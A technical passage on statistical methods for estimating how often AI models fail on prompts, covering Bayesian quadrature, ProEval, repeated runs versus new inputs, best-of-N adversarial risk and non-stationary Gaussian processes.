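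The rule for S is also easier to compute. Zhu and Li point out that Bayesian quadrature needs integrals of the kernel, whereas IMSE needs integrals of a product of two kernels, which have fewer exact formulas. On a finite list of prompts, the evaluator multiplies the covariance matrix by the usage weights once, then squares each entry of the result and divides the square by that prompt's variance plus noise.

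### When tests differ in cost

The gain divided by the current variance of S is the squared correlation between S and the proposed test's result. In the example, this is 0.44 for B and 0.22 for E. *Active Multi-Information Source Bayesian Quadrature* (Gessner, Gonzalez and Mahsereci, 2019) shows that several other goals, such as maximising the information gained about S, are increasing functions of this squared correlation. If all tests cost the same, these goals all lead to the same choice.

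This stops being true when the costs differ and the evaluator divides each measure by cost. Suppose a test of B takes 11 hours and a test of E takes 5. E reduces the variance of S by more per hour (0.0082 against 0.0074), but B provides slightly more information per hour (0.039 bits against 0.037). Gessner and colleagues found that some of these ratios lead to sensible choices, while others, such as the increase in precision (one divided by the variance) per unit of cost, lead to pathological ones.

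The paper mainly studies less expensive substitutes for the expensive function. Its method fits one surrogate to both functions, with a kernel that also specifies how strongly they are correlated, so a result from the substitute updates the estimate for the expensive function. On an epidemic model, this used the budget more efficiently than running only the expensive simulation. An evaluator might try the same with an automated grader and a human rater, though the experiments did not involve AI models.

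### ProEval's estimation algorithm

*Active Surrogate Estimators* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues) had already evaluated models by using a surrogate to predict the errors on untested points, instead of averaging over the tested ones. ProEval does this with Bayesian quadrature. It follows the usual sequential loop and uses the gain for S as its acquisition rule. Its estimate is the average of the surrogate's predictions over all the questions in the benchmark.

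With the linear kernel on earlier scores, the acquisition rule first selects a question that separates generally strong models from generally weak ones, with some allowance for the question's own variance. Up to a constant, an earlier model's entry in the feature list, averaged over all questions, is that model's overall failure rate minus the mean for all earlier models. The covariance between a question and S is therefore the covariance, across earlier models, between failure on that question and overall failure rate.

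In the earlier example with four models and three questions, the models' overall failure rates are 67%, 67%, 0% and 33%. Models 1 and 2 failed questions A and B, so those questions have a gain of 0.056. Only model 4 failed C, and its failure rate is close to average, so C has a gain of 0.002. When the new model fails A, the estimate of S rises from 42% to 58%.

By the same algebra, the prior mean of S is the average failure rate of the earlier models, and its prior standard deviation is the standard deviation of their failure rates.

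Huang and colleagues also use the linear kernel to save computation. All of the surrogate's uncertainty fits in a square matrix Q with one row per earlier model. Q starts as the identity matrix, and φ̄ is the average feature list:

$$\mathrm{gain}_S(x) = \frac{\big(\bar\phi^\top Q\,\phi(x)\big)^2}{\phi(x)^\top Q\,\phi(x)+\sigma_n^2}$$

After a test at x, they update Q by subtracting Qφ(x)φ(x)ᵀQ divided by the same denominator. With 15 earlier models, Q has 15 rows no matter how many questions the benchmark contains.

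### Results on nine datasets

Huang and colleagues tested 16 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Qwen on nine datasets. Two of the datasets contain images, which made them unsuitable for two of the models. The main results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a budget of 1% of each dataset, or 7 to 20 tests. The table gives the absolute error of the estimated failure rate. The columns for random sampling and random selection are averages of five runs. The columns for chosen tests come from a single run each because the selection is deterministic.

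| Dataset | Random sampling | Earlier scores, random selection | Earlier scores, chosen tests | Raw prompt features, chosen tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 0.100 | 0.064 | 0.067 | 0.178 |
| DIVE | 0.108 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| GQA | 0.052 | 0.023 | 0.016 | 0.177 |
| GSM8K | 0.040 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| Jigsaw | 0.053 | 0.033 | 0.016 | 0.048 |
| MMLU (professional law) | 0.063 | 0.048 | 0.006 | 0.080 |
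| StrategyQA | 0.062 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.128 |
| SVAMP | 0.065 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.083 |
| ToxicChat | 0.064 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.125 |

Using features from earlier scores, the method beat random sampling on every dataset. It also beat four baselines that used a simpler surrogate to guide the sampling and a reweighting formula to correct for it.

Four of the datasets concern safety: DICES, DIVE, Jigsaw (online comments) and ToxicChat (conversations with chatbots). On all four, the model acts as a judge and fails when its label disagrees with the human one. The results therefore show how well the method estimates a model's accuracy at recognising unsafe content, but not how well it estimates how often a model behaves unsafely.

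The claim of 8 to 65 times fewer tests comes from four of the datasets (Jigsaw, GSM8K, the law questions and GQA), again for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With earlier scores, one or two tests were often enough to come within one percentage point. In their plain-language summary for the ICML conference, Huang and colleagues give only the upper end, "up to 65 times fewer questions".

Counting tests only until the error first reaches one point favors a method whose estimate fluctuates. An estimate can pass close to the true rate and then drift away, and an evaluator who doesn't know the true rate can't tell when to stop. After the full 1% budget, the error was back above one point on Jigsaw, GSM8K and GQA.

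### The prior and the placement

Unlike random sampling, ProEval uses earlier models' results and chooses its tests. Comparing it with random selection under the same prior separates the effects of these two differences. The table below shows the published errors in percentage points, averaged over the nine datasets for Gemini 2.5 Flash and, separately, over all 140 available model-dataset combinations.

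| Method | Gemini 2.5 Flash | All 16 models |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| Raw prompt features, random selection | 9.2 | 5.7 |
| Raw prompt features, chosen tests | 10.6 | 5.5 |
| Earlier scores, random selection | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| Earlier scores, chosen tests | 1.5 | 3.8 |

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the prior accounts for about four fifths of the reduction in error from 6.7 to 1.5 percentage points. Over all the models, it accounts for about two thirds of a smaller reduction. Compared with random selection using the same prior, choosing the tests lowered the error by about one percentage point on average, less than the prior did. It gave a lower error in 95 of the 140 combinations, a higher error in 36 and the same error in 9.

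The main table also makes the method look better than it does across all the models, because it shows Gemini 2.5 Flash, which has the lowest average error of the 16 models with earlier scores, by a narrow margin. Across all 16, the method's error is about half that of random sampling. Random sampling needs four times as many tests to halve its error, so using the method is roughly equivalent to running four times as many tests, which is well below the advertised range.

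On ToxicChat, the prior alone can give an accurate estimate. The variant that rounds its predictions appears to have predicted a pass on every question. If so, its error for each model equals that model's true failure rate, which puts all 16 models between 3.8% and 6.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate is 5.4%, and the average for the other 15 is 5.2%. An evaluator who guessed that average without running Gemini 2.5 Flash would have been off by 0.2 points, the same as ProEval after 15 tests.

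Using history this way is sensible if the new model is similar to the old ones. However, the standard deviation of those 15 failure rates is only 0.7 points. A model that failed on 15% of the questions would be more than 14 standard deviations from the prior mean, so the surrogate would assign almost no probability to a failure rate that high, which is the most important kind of result to catch.

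For four models on DICES, the test results appear to have had no effect on the estimate. Random selection gave the same error in all five runs, and choosing the tests gave that error too. This is probably because the filter on source models left only one earlier model. With only one model, subtracting the average makes every feature zero, so no test result can change the estimate.

Raw prompt features, which come from an off-the-shelf text embedding, beat random sampling on average across the 16 models, with an error of 5.5 points. But choosing the tests contributed almost nothing to that, since random selection with the same features had an error of 5.7. The worst case was Gemini 2.5 Flash, for which raw features did worse than random sampling on seven of the nine datasets, and by a lot on DICES, GQA, StrategyQA and ToxicChat. On GQA the error was 17.7 points, against 5.2 for random sampling.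 The gain formula relies on the covariances, and if they are wrong it will pick tests that provide little information about S.

Even so, individual cells are weak evidence. When Huang and colleagues withheld all earlier results and set the prior mean to 0.5, the error of raw features on ToxicChat fell from 12.5 points to 0.3. Less information should not make an estimate forty times more accurate, so one or both of those results probably owed a lot to luck. The value of placement is also unsettled in the wider literature. Mahsereci and Karvonen say it is highly unclear when an evaluator should use the surrogate to choose points, and note that points chosen without it often perform well.

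### What the theorem guarantees

Huang and colleagues also prove that their estimator is unbiased and that its error has an upper limit. The theorem assumes that

- the failure functions of the new model and all earlier models are draws from one GP, whose mean and kernel are unknown
- every result equals the failure function plus normal noise of constant variance
- all the earlier models answered the same M questions
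- the number of earlier models, N, is much larger than the number of tests on the new model, t.

Let S_t be the estimate that an evaluator would get from the true prior after t tests, and Ŝ_t the estimate from the learned prior. The theorem states that Ŝ_t equals S_t on average, and that with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$|\hat S_t - S_t| \le \sqrt{\frac{4M\left(t+1+2\sqrt{tL}+2L-2/N\right)}{(N-t-2)\,\delta}\,(\kappa+\sigma_n^2)}, \qquad L=\log\frac{4M}{\delta}$$

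where κ is an upper limit on the prior variance at any question.

ProEval's estimate is unbiased in a weaker sense than the average of a random sample, which equals the true failure rate on average for any fixed failure function. ProEval's estimate is only guaranteed to match, on average, the estimate that the true prior would give, and only if the new model is drawn from the same process as the earlier models.

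The experiments also fall outside the theorem's conditions. They used at most 15 earlier models and up to 20 tests. With 15 earlier models and the 13 tests that make up 1% of GSM8K, N − t − 2 is zero and the bound is infinite.

Huang and colleagues say the bound is useful only if the number of earlier models grows faster than the number of questions. They argue that a developer could have more models than questions by counting every training checkpoint and every variation in settings. But checkpoints from one training run are closely related, so they provide less information about the prior than the same number of separate models. Having slightly more models than questions is also far from enough. With GSM8K's 1,319 questions, 1,320 earlier models, 13 tests, 95% confidence and κ + σ_n² equal to 0.25 (the largest variance a pass/fail score can have), the bound on the error is about 35, for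 a quantity that lies between 0 and 1. Bringing the bound below 1 would take about 1.6 million earlier models.

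## A new input or a repeat of an old one

A language model can pass a prompt on one run and fail it on the next, so an evaluator can use each test after the first on either a new input or a replicate, which is another run on an input already tested. A new input is usually the better choice for estimating the overall failure rate S.

### What repeats do to the error

Suppose an evaluator draws m inputs at random from the usage distribution, runs the model r times on each, and reports the fraction of all runs that fail. At a given input x, the fraction of failures has mean g(x) and variance g(x)(1 − g(x))/r. The failure rate g(x) also varies from input to input, with variance Var[g]. The two variances add up, and averaging over m independent inputs divides their sum by m:

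$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat S] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[g]}{m} + \frac{E[g(1-g)]}{mr}$$

When r = 1, this is the earlier split of S(1 − S), divided by the number of tests. Running the same inputs more times reduces only the second term.

For example, suppose 10% of inputs fail half the time and the rest never fail. Then S is 5%, Var[g] is 0.0225 and E[g(1 − g)] is 0.025. The table shows four ways to allocate 200 runs.

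| Inputs | Runs on each | First term | Second term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.00011 | 0.00013 | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 2 | 0.00023 | 0.00013 | 1.9 points |
| 40 | 5 | 0.00056 | 0.00013 | 2.6 points |
| 20 | 10 | 0.00113 | 0.00013 | 3.5 points |

The second term stays the same because the total number of runs does, but the first grows because fewer inputs represent the whole space. With only 20 inputs, there is a 12% chance that none of them can fail, and the evaluator would then see 200 runs without a failure. At ten runs per input, the evaluator would need about 105 inputs, or 1,050 runs, to get back to 1.5 points.

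If every run costs the same, one run per input is never worse than any other split, and it is better unless all inputs have the same failure rate. An evaluator who repeats inputs also has to account for the repeats when calculating the error bar. Treating the 200 runs on 20 inputs as independent gives a standard error of 1.5 points, less than half the true figure.

Results on real models show that repeating prompts adds little to an estimate of the average. In Broadwater and Broadwater's AIRBench experiment, 7.50% of Qwen's responses were unsafe with five runs per prompt and 7.54% with 150. For Gemma, the figure was 0.63% in both cases.

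### When repeats are worth it

New inputs can cost more than repeats. An agent evaluation may need someone to build a simulated company network, which the evaluator can then reuse at little extra cost. If preparing an input costs c₀ and each run costs c₁, the number of runs per input that gives the lowest variance for a fixed total cost is

$$r^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_0}{c_1}\cdot\frac{E[g(1-g)]}{\mathrm{Var}[g]}}$$

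In the example, if preparing an input costs nine times as much as a run, the formula gives about three runs per input. For the price of 200 inputs with one run each, the evaluator could have 166 inputs with three runs each, which would lower the standard error only from 1.5 points to 1.4. If preparation costs 99 times as much as a run, the best number is about ten runs per input, and the standard error falls from 1.5 points to 1.2.

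An evaluator can estimate the two variances in this formula from a pilot with two runs per input. The share of inputs on which the two runs disagree estimates twice E[g(1 − g)]. In the example, they would disagree on 5% of inputs. With one run per input, the evaluator can estimate only the sum of the two variances.

Repeats are also the only option when the evaluator cares about a short, fixed list of prompts and has already tested them all. The first term of the variance then disappears because the evaluator isn't sampling inputs. Suppose the list has 20 prompts, two of which fail half the time while the others never fail. Ten runs on each prompt give a standard error of 1.1 points for the average over the list. An evaluator who knew which two prompts were unreliable could split the same 200 runs evenly between them and reduce the standard error to 0.35 points. A later section covers stratified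 allocation, which tries to get close to this improvement by learning where the results vary.

### The noise level at which a replicate wins

An evaluator who wants to estimate g across the input space can use the IMSE, the average posterior variance, to choose between testing a new input and repeating an old one. The earlier formula for gain(t), the reduction in IMSE from a test at t, applies to both if the constant noise variance σ_n² is replaced with σ²(t), which can differ between inputs.

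A replicate starts at a disadvantage because earlier runs have already reduced the uncertainty at that input. Let G be the gain from the best available replicate. A new input t does no better if gain(t) is at most G, and rearranging this inequality gives the condition that Binois and colleagues derived:

$$\sigma^2(t) \;\ge\; \frac{\int c_n(x,t)^2\,w(x)\,dx}{G} - v_n(t)$$

If this holds for every untested input, the best next test is a replicate.

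In the temperature example, with a prior standard deviation of 10 points, a length-scale of 0.3, uniform weights from 0 to 1, and one run at a time, the IMSE rule puts the first run at 0.5. If the noise variance is 0.25 everywhere, the second and third runs also go to 0.5, because a single pass/fail result contains so little information that the middle of the range is still the most useful place to test. The fourth run goes to about 0.4 (0.6 would be equally good).

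The second run repeats the first input if the noise variance is above about 0.11, which corresponds to a failure rate between 13% and 87%. At a failure rate of 10%, the noise variance is 0.09 and the second run uses a new input at about 0.4, but its gain is only 0.1% higher than that of a repeat.

The choice between a new input and a repeat matters much more when large parts of the range are untested. After 20 runs at temperature 0.2 with 8 failures, another 20 at the same temperature would lower the IMSE by 0.0007, while 20 runs at 0.7 would lower it by 0.0020. Repeating 0.2 would be better only if the average of the 20 runs at 0.7 had a noise variance above 0.049, and for pass/fail results that variance can't exceed 0.0125.

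Repeating a prompt is least useful when the prompts are unrelated. If a result on one prompt doesn't help predict results on the others, and all prompts have the same weight, prior variance and noise, the IMSE rule tests every prompt once before repeating any.

### Learning the noise

The condition depends on the noise at untested inputs. Binois and colleagues illustrate this with two noise curves that agree at all five tested inputs but differ in between. The best next test is a replicate under one curve and a new input under the other. The evaluator therefore needs a model of the noise as well as of g.

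They solve this by fitting a second Gaussian process, jointly with the first, to the logarithm of the noise variance. Using the logarithm keeps the predicted variance positive. For pass/fail results this second process is mostly unnecessary, because the failure rate already determines the variance. It helps more when the evaluator grades severity on a scale, since two prompts with the same average score can have very different spreads.

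They also use an older formula for dividing a fixed number of runs among inputs that the evaluator has already chosen. Each input's share is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\sigma^2(x_i)\,\big[(K+N)^{-1}W(K+N)^{-1}\big]_{ii}}$$

where W is the matrix of kernel integrals from the IMSE calculation. The term in square brackets measures how strongly noise at that input affects predictions across the map. If two inputs are equal in this respect, and the model fails half the time on one and 1% of the time on the other, the first should get about five times as many runs.

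### Looking ahead

Choosing one test at a time doesn't account for the fact that a new input can be tested again later. Planning the whole remaining budget would, but it takes far too much computation. As a compromise, Binois and colleagues look h tests beyond the next one and consider only plans with exactly one new input.

1. One plan tests the new input immediately and then adds h replicates, choosing the best tested input each time.
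2. Each of the other h plans starts with a replicate and tests a new input at one of the later steps.
3. The evaluator calculates the IMSE at the end of every plan, which requires no results if the kernel and noise model stay fixed.
4. The evaluator carries out the first test of the best plan and starts again.

In one example with h = 3, the best plan was three replicates followed by a new input, so the next test was a replicate. Only one of the h + 1 plans begins with a new input, so looking further ahead tends to produce more replicates, although the tendency is weak.

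They propose two ways to adjust h during the experiment. One aims for a chosen ratio of distinct inputs to runs. The other compares the runs at each input with the number the allocation formula recommends, and tends to look further ahead when some inputs are far short of that number.

### Results on simulators

Binois and colleagues tried the method on two artificial problems and two simulators, none of which involved AI models. On a test function with one input and a budget of 500 runs, the two most accurate versions were the one that looked four tests ahead and the one that adjusted h by the allocation formula. The version that adjusted h used only 60 distinct inputs and ran some of them as many as 30 times.

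On 1,000 randomly generated problems with one input, uneven noise and a budget of 200 runs, sequential placement with a learned noise model gave the best predictions. With a surrogate that assumed constant noise, sequential placement was not significantly better than an even grid (p = 0.10). Most of the benefit of choosing tests sequentially therefore seems to have come from learning how the noise varied. A fixed design with random numbers of replicates was better at estimating the noise itself.

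On an epidemic simulator with two inputs and 500 runs, the amount of replication made almost no difference to prediction error, though heavier replication scored better on a measure that also accounts for the error bars. More replication also cut computing time, from 812 seconds with almost no replicates to 257 seconds when the method looked two tests ahead.

For an inventory simulator, new inputs were more useful than repeats because the noise was smaller relative to the variation between inputs. With 2,000 runs, adjusting h by the allocation formula eventually did as well as the best fixed setting and used 1,086 distinct inputs on average. Aiming for one distinct input per five runs took 183 minutes instead of 682 but led to far too few new inputs.

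When each test takes hours, saving a few minutes of computation doesn't help. Lookahead is therefore much less valuable for a 200-run agent evaluation than for a fast, noisy simulator with thousands of runs. For the agent evaluation, a reasonable noise model matters more than lookahead.

### Repeated prompts and temperature

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) ran four models on 90 safety prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. Each prompt had 100 runs at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. An automated judge, GPT-4o mini, counted a response as a failure if it was harmful or incoherent, or if it did not clearly refuse a harmful request.

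In a calibration test on Gemma 3n E4B with different prompts, the failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. But in the main experiment the rate was roughly flat for Gemma, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B, and for GPT-OSS 20B it fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to 3% at 0.8. Most of GPT-OSS's failures at temperature 0 were incoherent output. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that failures rise with temperature, even though they do in the invented examples in earlier sections.

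Broadwater also argues that a few runs per prompt can hide large differences between models. With three runs per prompt at temperature 0, Gemma had a safety score of 0.978 and GPT-OSS had 0.989, but with 100 runs their failure rates were 19.5% and 7.8%. A safe response scores 1, a failure to refuse clearly scores 0.5, and anything worse scores 0. Gemma's 100-run results would score 0.88 on that scale, about 0.1 lower than its three-run score.

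Repeats alone can't explain this gap. Both measurements used the same prompts and temperature, and with 270 independent runs the standard error would be under 0.02. Something else probably differed, so the comparison is poor evidence that a few runs per prompt understate the average failure rate.

### Finding prompts that fail occasionally

Running each prompt only a few times misses many of the prompts that can fail. A prompt with no failures in five runs could still have a failure rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 5% in five runs and 78% in 150 runs.

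In Broadwater and Broadwater's experiment, the number of prompts with at least one failure rose from 771 in the five-run set to 1,554 in the 150-run set for Qwen, and from 84 to 290 for Gemma. The overall failure rates hardly changed. The extra runs helped find prompts to fix but added almost nothing to the estimate of S.

Running every prompt 150 times takes 854,100 runs per model, so Broadwater and Broadwater tried to predict which clean prompts were most worth running again. They trained a classifier on the five-run results, using each prompt's embedding and simple features of its text, and ranked prompts held out of training. For Qwen, the top tenth of the clean prompts contained 201 of the 790 hidden failures, compared with about 79 for a random tenth. For Gemma, the top tenth contained 40 of 214, compared with about 21. The ranking usefully reduces the runs needed to find hidden failures,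 but a low rank does not show that a prompt is safe.

### Many attempts at the same prompt

Repeats are also necessary for estimating the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. The chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds, averaged over inputs, is

$$E\big[1-(1-g(x))^N\big]$$

The share of prompts that fail at least once over repeated attempts depends on how failures are distributed among prompts, as well as on S, the average failure rate per attempt. If 10% of prompts fail half the time and the rest never fail, 20 attempts per prompt will produce at least one failure on about 10% of prompts. If every prompt fails 5% of the time, they will do so on about 64%. S is 5% in both cases, so running each prompt once can't distinguish them.

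In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) fit a Beta distribution to the success rates across 159 harmful requests and extrapolate from it. For predictions of success within 1,000 attempts, reducing the runs per request from 200 to 50 raised the average error from 1.3 points to 2.3. In a separate comparison, reducing the number of requests from 159 to 40 raised the error from 1.7 points to 2.9. The two comparisons used different settings, but repeats appear to matter about as much as new inputs for this quantity.

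### Letting the results choose the repeats

In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) use the results so far to choose each repeat. They give every prompt its own Beta distribution for the pass rate and assume that prompts are unrelated. With a prior of Beta(0.5, 0.5), *a* passes and *b* failures give a posterior of Beta(0.5 + *a*, 0.5 + *b*). The study has since been extended to agents.

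The goal is to estimate how many prompts have a pass rate above a threshold. If γ_j is the probability that prompt j's pass rate is above the threshold, the variance of this number is the sum of γ_j(1 − γ_j). The greedy rule runs the prompt that is expected to reduce this sum the most, while the baseline, round-robin, runs the prompts in order.

Suppose the threshold is 90%, one prompt has passed all ten of its runs, and another has passed five of ten. The first has an 86% chance of being above the threshold, and the second has about a 0.05% chance, so the greedy rule repeats the first. An evaluator estimating S would repeat the second, because the variance of its pass rate is almost six times as large. Kher and colleagues' savings therefore don't carry over to estimating an overall failure rate.

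The table shows how many fewer runs the greedy rule needed to match the error that round-robin reached with its full budget. Kher and colleagues simulated both methods using stored responses.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Threshold | Runs saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (questions requiring web searches) | 27 | 90% | 40% |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 15 | 90% | 47% |
| MT-Bench (preference for one model over another) | 80 | 75% | 48% |
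| JailbreakBench (refusal of harmful requests) | 100 | 95% | 0% |

On JailbreakBench, the model refused nearly every request almost every time, so the rule had little basis for choosing one prompt over another. With thresholds of 80% or lower, the rule saved between 54% and 84%.

The greedy rule's advantage on the two agent benchmarks depends heavily on the definition of error. When Kher and colleagues measured error against the posterior from all the stored runs, round-robin's error after ten runs per prompt was more than three times the greedy rule's. When they measured it against the number of prompts whose observed pass rate exceeded the threshold, round-robin's error was only 2% larger on ALFWorld and 11% larger on GAIA. They point out that this count is noisy because each prompt has only 20 stored runs. The greedy rule clearly approaches the full posterior sooner, but the evidence that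 it is closer to the truth is much weaker.

Repeating questions gave information that a single run did not. The model answered 17 of the 27 GAIA questions correctly in a single run with its randomness turned off, but under the posterior, the most likely number of questions with a pass rate above 90% was six.

Kher and colleagues' posterior remains valid when results determine the next test, but only if their model of the pass rates is right. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, want a guarantee that holds for any language model. They predict a lower bound on the number of runs before a prompt produces its first unsafe response, and calibrate it to hold for a chosen share of future prompts, such as 90%. This requires future prompts to come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. Their method divides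 a fixed budget unevenly among the calibration prompts, but the maximum number of runs for each prompt can depend only on the prompt. Raising that maximum in response to the model's answers would invalidate the guarantee.

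## Failure rates that vary quickly in some regions and slowly in others

Wang and Joseph (2025), in *Active Learning via Heteroskedastic Rational Kriging*, show how a stationary GP can misplace tests. Their example is a graph of the motion of a weight on a spring. The weight slides across a rough surface, swinging widely at first, then less and less until it stops. They fitted the GP to eight points on the curve and placed a ninth where the posterior variance was largest. This point fell on the right, where the weight has almost stopped and the curve is nearly flat, even though the wide swings on the left are much harder to predict.

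The GP's error bars were about equally wide on both sides because, with fixed parameters, they depend only on where the tests are. Wang and Joseph point out that choosing tests adaptively can then be worse than planning them all in advance, because placing tests one at a time spreads them less evenly.

A failure rate could have a similar shape. A chatbot might fail on 2% of messages at almost any conversation length, then fail on most of them once the conversation nearly fills its context window (the amount of text it can process at once).

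### When earlier results can improve placement

Earlier results can improve placement if the evaluator uses them to re-estimate the length-scales or the noise, to look for the point where g crosses a threshold, or to fit a surrogate whose uncertainty can differ between regions. A much more accurate map of g may still improve the estimate of the overall failure rate S only slightly.

A classical theorem explains part of the reason. *Optimal Algorithms for Numerical Integration* (Novak, 2023) credits it to Smolyak and Bakhvalov. Suppose an evaluator wants the average of a function that is known to belong to some class F, can measure the function exactly at n inputs, and judges a method by its largest error over all functions in F. If F is convex (any mixture of two functions in F is also in F) and symmetric (if h is in F, so is −h), then some fixed set of n inputs with fixed weights does as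 well as any adaptive method.

Most of the proof is short:

1. Apply the adaptive method to the function that is zero everywhere, and note the inputs it tests.
2. Take any function h in F that is zero at all of those inputs. The method gets the same results for h and −h, so it tests the same inputs and returns the same estimate for both.
3. The averages of h and −h are on opposite sides of zero, at equal distances from it. The estimate must therefore miss at least one of them by that distance or more.

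The adaptive method's worst error is therefore at least

$$\sup_{\substack{h\in F\\ h(x_1)=\dots=h(x_n)=0}}\left|\int h(x)\,p(x)\,dx\right|$$

The rest of the proof shows that fixed weights on the same inputs achieve this bound.

The theorem covers some realistic assumptions about failure rates. Suppose an evaluator knows only that g lies between 0 and 1 and changes by at most a certain amount per unit of temperature. The class of such functions is convex, and it is symmetric around 50% because swapping failures and passes gives another function in the class. With exact measurements, adaptive placement therefore can't reduce the worst-case error in S.

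The class of functions that are flat apart from one steep place is not convex, because a mixture of two such functions can have two steep places. As an extreme case, suppose a model never fails below some unknown temperature c and always fails above it, and usage is spread evenly over temperatures from 0 to 1. Ten evenly spaced tests narrow c to an interval of length 1/11, so an estimate of S from the interval's midpoint can be off by 4.5 percentage points. Ten tests that each halve the remaining interval reduce the maximum error to 0.05 percentage points. The adaptive method does this well only because the evaluator knew in advance that there was exactly one jump.

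Novak (2014), in *Some Results on the Complexity of Numerical Integration*, notes that the theorem does not cover several important classes. The theorem also applies only to deterministic methods. If a method may choose inputs at random, adapting helps a lot for some convex, symmetric classes, a result that Novak attributes to Stefan Heinrich.

If the surrogate's uncertainty depends on the results, adapting also carries a risk that a few early passes could make a region look safe and keep later tests away from it. In *Convergence Guarantees for Adaptive Bayesian Quadrature Methods*, Kanagawa and Hennig (2019) proved that a broad class of adaptive methods avoids making such errors permanent. If a method meets a condition they call weak adaptivity, its estimate converges to the true integral as the number of tests grows. They also derived convergence rates, which they describe as informative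 but not tight, so the real error may shrink faster. These results do not establish that an adaptive method is more accurate than a fixed design after 200 tests.

### Splitting the input space

A treed GP divides the input space into rectangular regions and fits a separate GP in each. For example, the first split might separate temperatures below 0.7 from those above it, and a second might divide the upper part by the number of tools. Within a region r, the failure function has a linear trend plus a GP with its own variance and length-scales. Apart from any prior that the trends share, the covariance is

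$$k(x,x') = \begin{cases}\sigma_r^2\,k_r(x,x') & \text{if } x \text{ and } x' \text{ are both in region } r\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if they are in different regions}\end{cases}$$

Gramacy and Lee (2008), in *Adaptive design and analysis of supercomputer experiments*, fit this model by MCMC. The sampler repeatedly proposes adding, removing or moving a split, keeps changes in proportion to how well they explain the data, and averages the predictions over all the trees it visits. A single tree's predictions jump suddenly at its borders, but the average is smooth where a border's position is uncertain, and the error bars are wider there.

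A test lowers the variance only within its own region, so the IMSE rule concentrates tests in regions with a large variance or a short length-scale. Splitting 200 results evenly between two regions also saves computation, because the cubes of the matrix sizes add up to 2 million instead of 8 million. But the MCMC has to repeat the calculation thousands of times.

Gramacy and Lee tested placement on a function of two inputs that has a peak and a dip in one quadrant of the input space and is almost flat elsewhere. Each method started with 20 tests and added 55, choosing each one from a list of candidates. Ways of making the list included a Latin hypercube and a maximum-entropy design, which keeps candidates far from each other and from existing tests. The table gives the typical prediction error when the rule for choosing tests minimised average variance.

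| Surrogate used to choose tests | Latin hypercube candidates | Maximum-entropy candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Treed GP | 0.0035 | 0.0375 |
| Stationary GP | 0.0493 | 0.0555 |

All four errors come from the same kind of treed surrogate fitted to the final data, so the differences come from where the tests were placed. With Latin hypercube candidates, the treed GP's choices cut the error by a factor of 14. With maximum-entropy candidates, most of that advantage disappeared. Gramacy and Lee explain that a maximum-entropy design may offer few candidates in the interesting corner because that corner already contains many tests. An evaluator who switches to a non-stationary surrogate but still chooses from evenly spaced candidates could likewise lose most of the benefit.

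The treed GP also took about 50 tests to learn where to split, and it beat a stationary GP with well-chosen parameters only after that. Of the first 80 tests, more than 54% were in the interesting corner.

The gain was smaller on a function of six inputs that gradually becomes more wiggly along one of them, with no natural border between smooth and wiggly regions. The error was 0.029 after 400 initial tests and 400 adaptive ones, compared with 0.036 for a fixed design of 800 tests.

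The method was developed for the Langley Glide-Back Booster, a reusable rocket booster that NASA was designing. Its aerodynamics change sharply at the speed of sound, and each simulation took 5 to 20 hours, about as long as the longer agent evaluations. An earlier campaign had used over 3,250 hand-picked runs. The adaptive method used 780, most of them near the speed of sound, and produced similar results. This comparison doesn't show how many runs a stationary GP would have needed.

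The booster study also had to deal with runs that finished at different times. Gramacy and Lee kept up to ten runs going at once and used the surrogate's prediction for each unfinished run until its result arrived. An evaluator running several agents in parallel could do the same.

Gramacy and Lian (2010), in *Gaussian process single-index models as emulators for computer experiments*, measured the benefit of splitting the input space when runs are not placed adaptively. They fitted surrogates to about 300 booster runs at a time and predicted the other 2,700. For a GP with a separate length-scale for each input, allowing splits reduced the median error from 83 to 65, on a measure that also accounts for the error bars. On two other problems, the sampler never split the space, so the treed GP behaved like an ordinary one. Using a treed GP when no splits are needed may therefore have little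 downside beyond the extra computing time.

A treed GP is one kind of piecewise GP, a family that allows g to jump at a border. An AI model's failure rate could jump, for example, where a misuse filter switches on above a certain risk score. A continuous GP fits such a jump badly. With a length-scale of 0.3, inputs at 0.69 and 0.71 have a correlation of 0.998, so failure rates of 0% and 100% at those inputs would be almost impossible under the model. To fit these rates, the GP has to shorten the length-scale everywhere or treat the difference as noise. A piecewise GP can put a border between the two inputs and keep a long length-scale on either side.

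The rectangular borders work well for settings that matter one at a time, and Gramacy and Lian note that splitting also works naturally for categories, such as sets of tools. They work less well for diagonal patterns. If a model fails only when the temperature and the share of the context window in use add up to more than 1.5, the tree has to approximate the diagonal border with a staircase of small regions, each of which needs its own tests. Wang and Joseph raise the related objection that methods based on local GPs may work poorly without a lot of data.

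### Warping the inputs

A deep GP stretches some parts of the input space and compresses others. In the two-layer version, a hidden function w moves each input to a new position, and an ordinary GP relates the new positions to the failure rate:

$$g(x) = f\big(w(x)\big), \qquad w \sim \mathrm{GP}(0,k_w), \quad f \sim \mathrm{GP}(0,k_f)$$

Suppose f has a length-scale of 1. If w maps temperatures 0.2 and 0.3 to points 0.1 apart, their failure rates have a correlation of 0.995. If it maps temperatures 0.7 and 0.8 to points 1.5 apart, the correlation is 0.32. The surrogate can therefore be almost flat at low temperatures and steep at high ones, even though both layers use stationary kernels.

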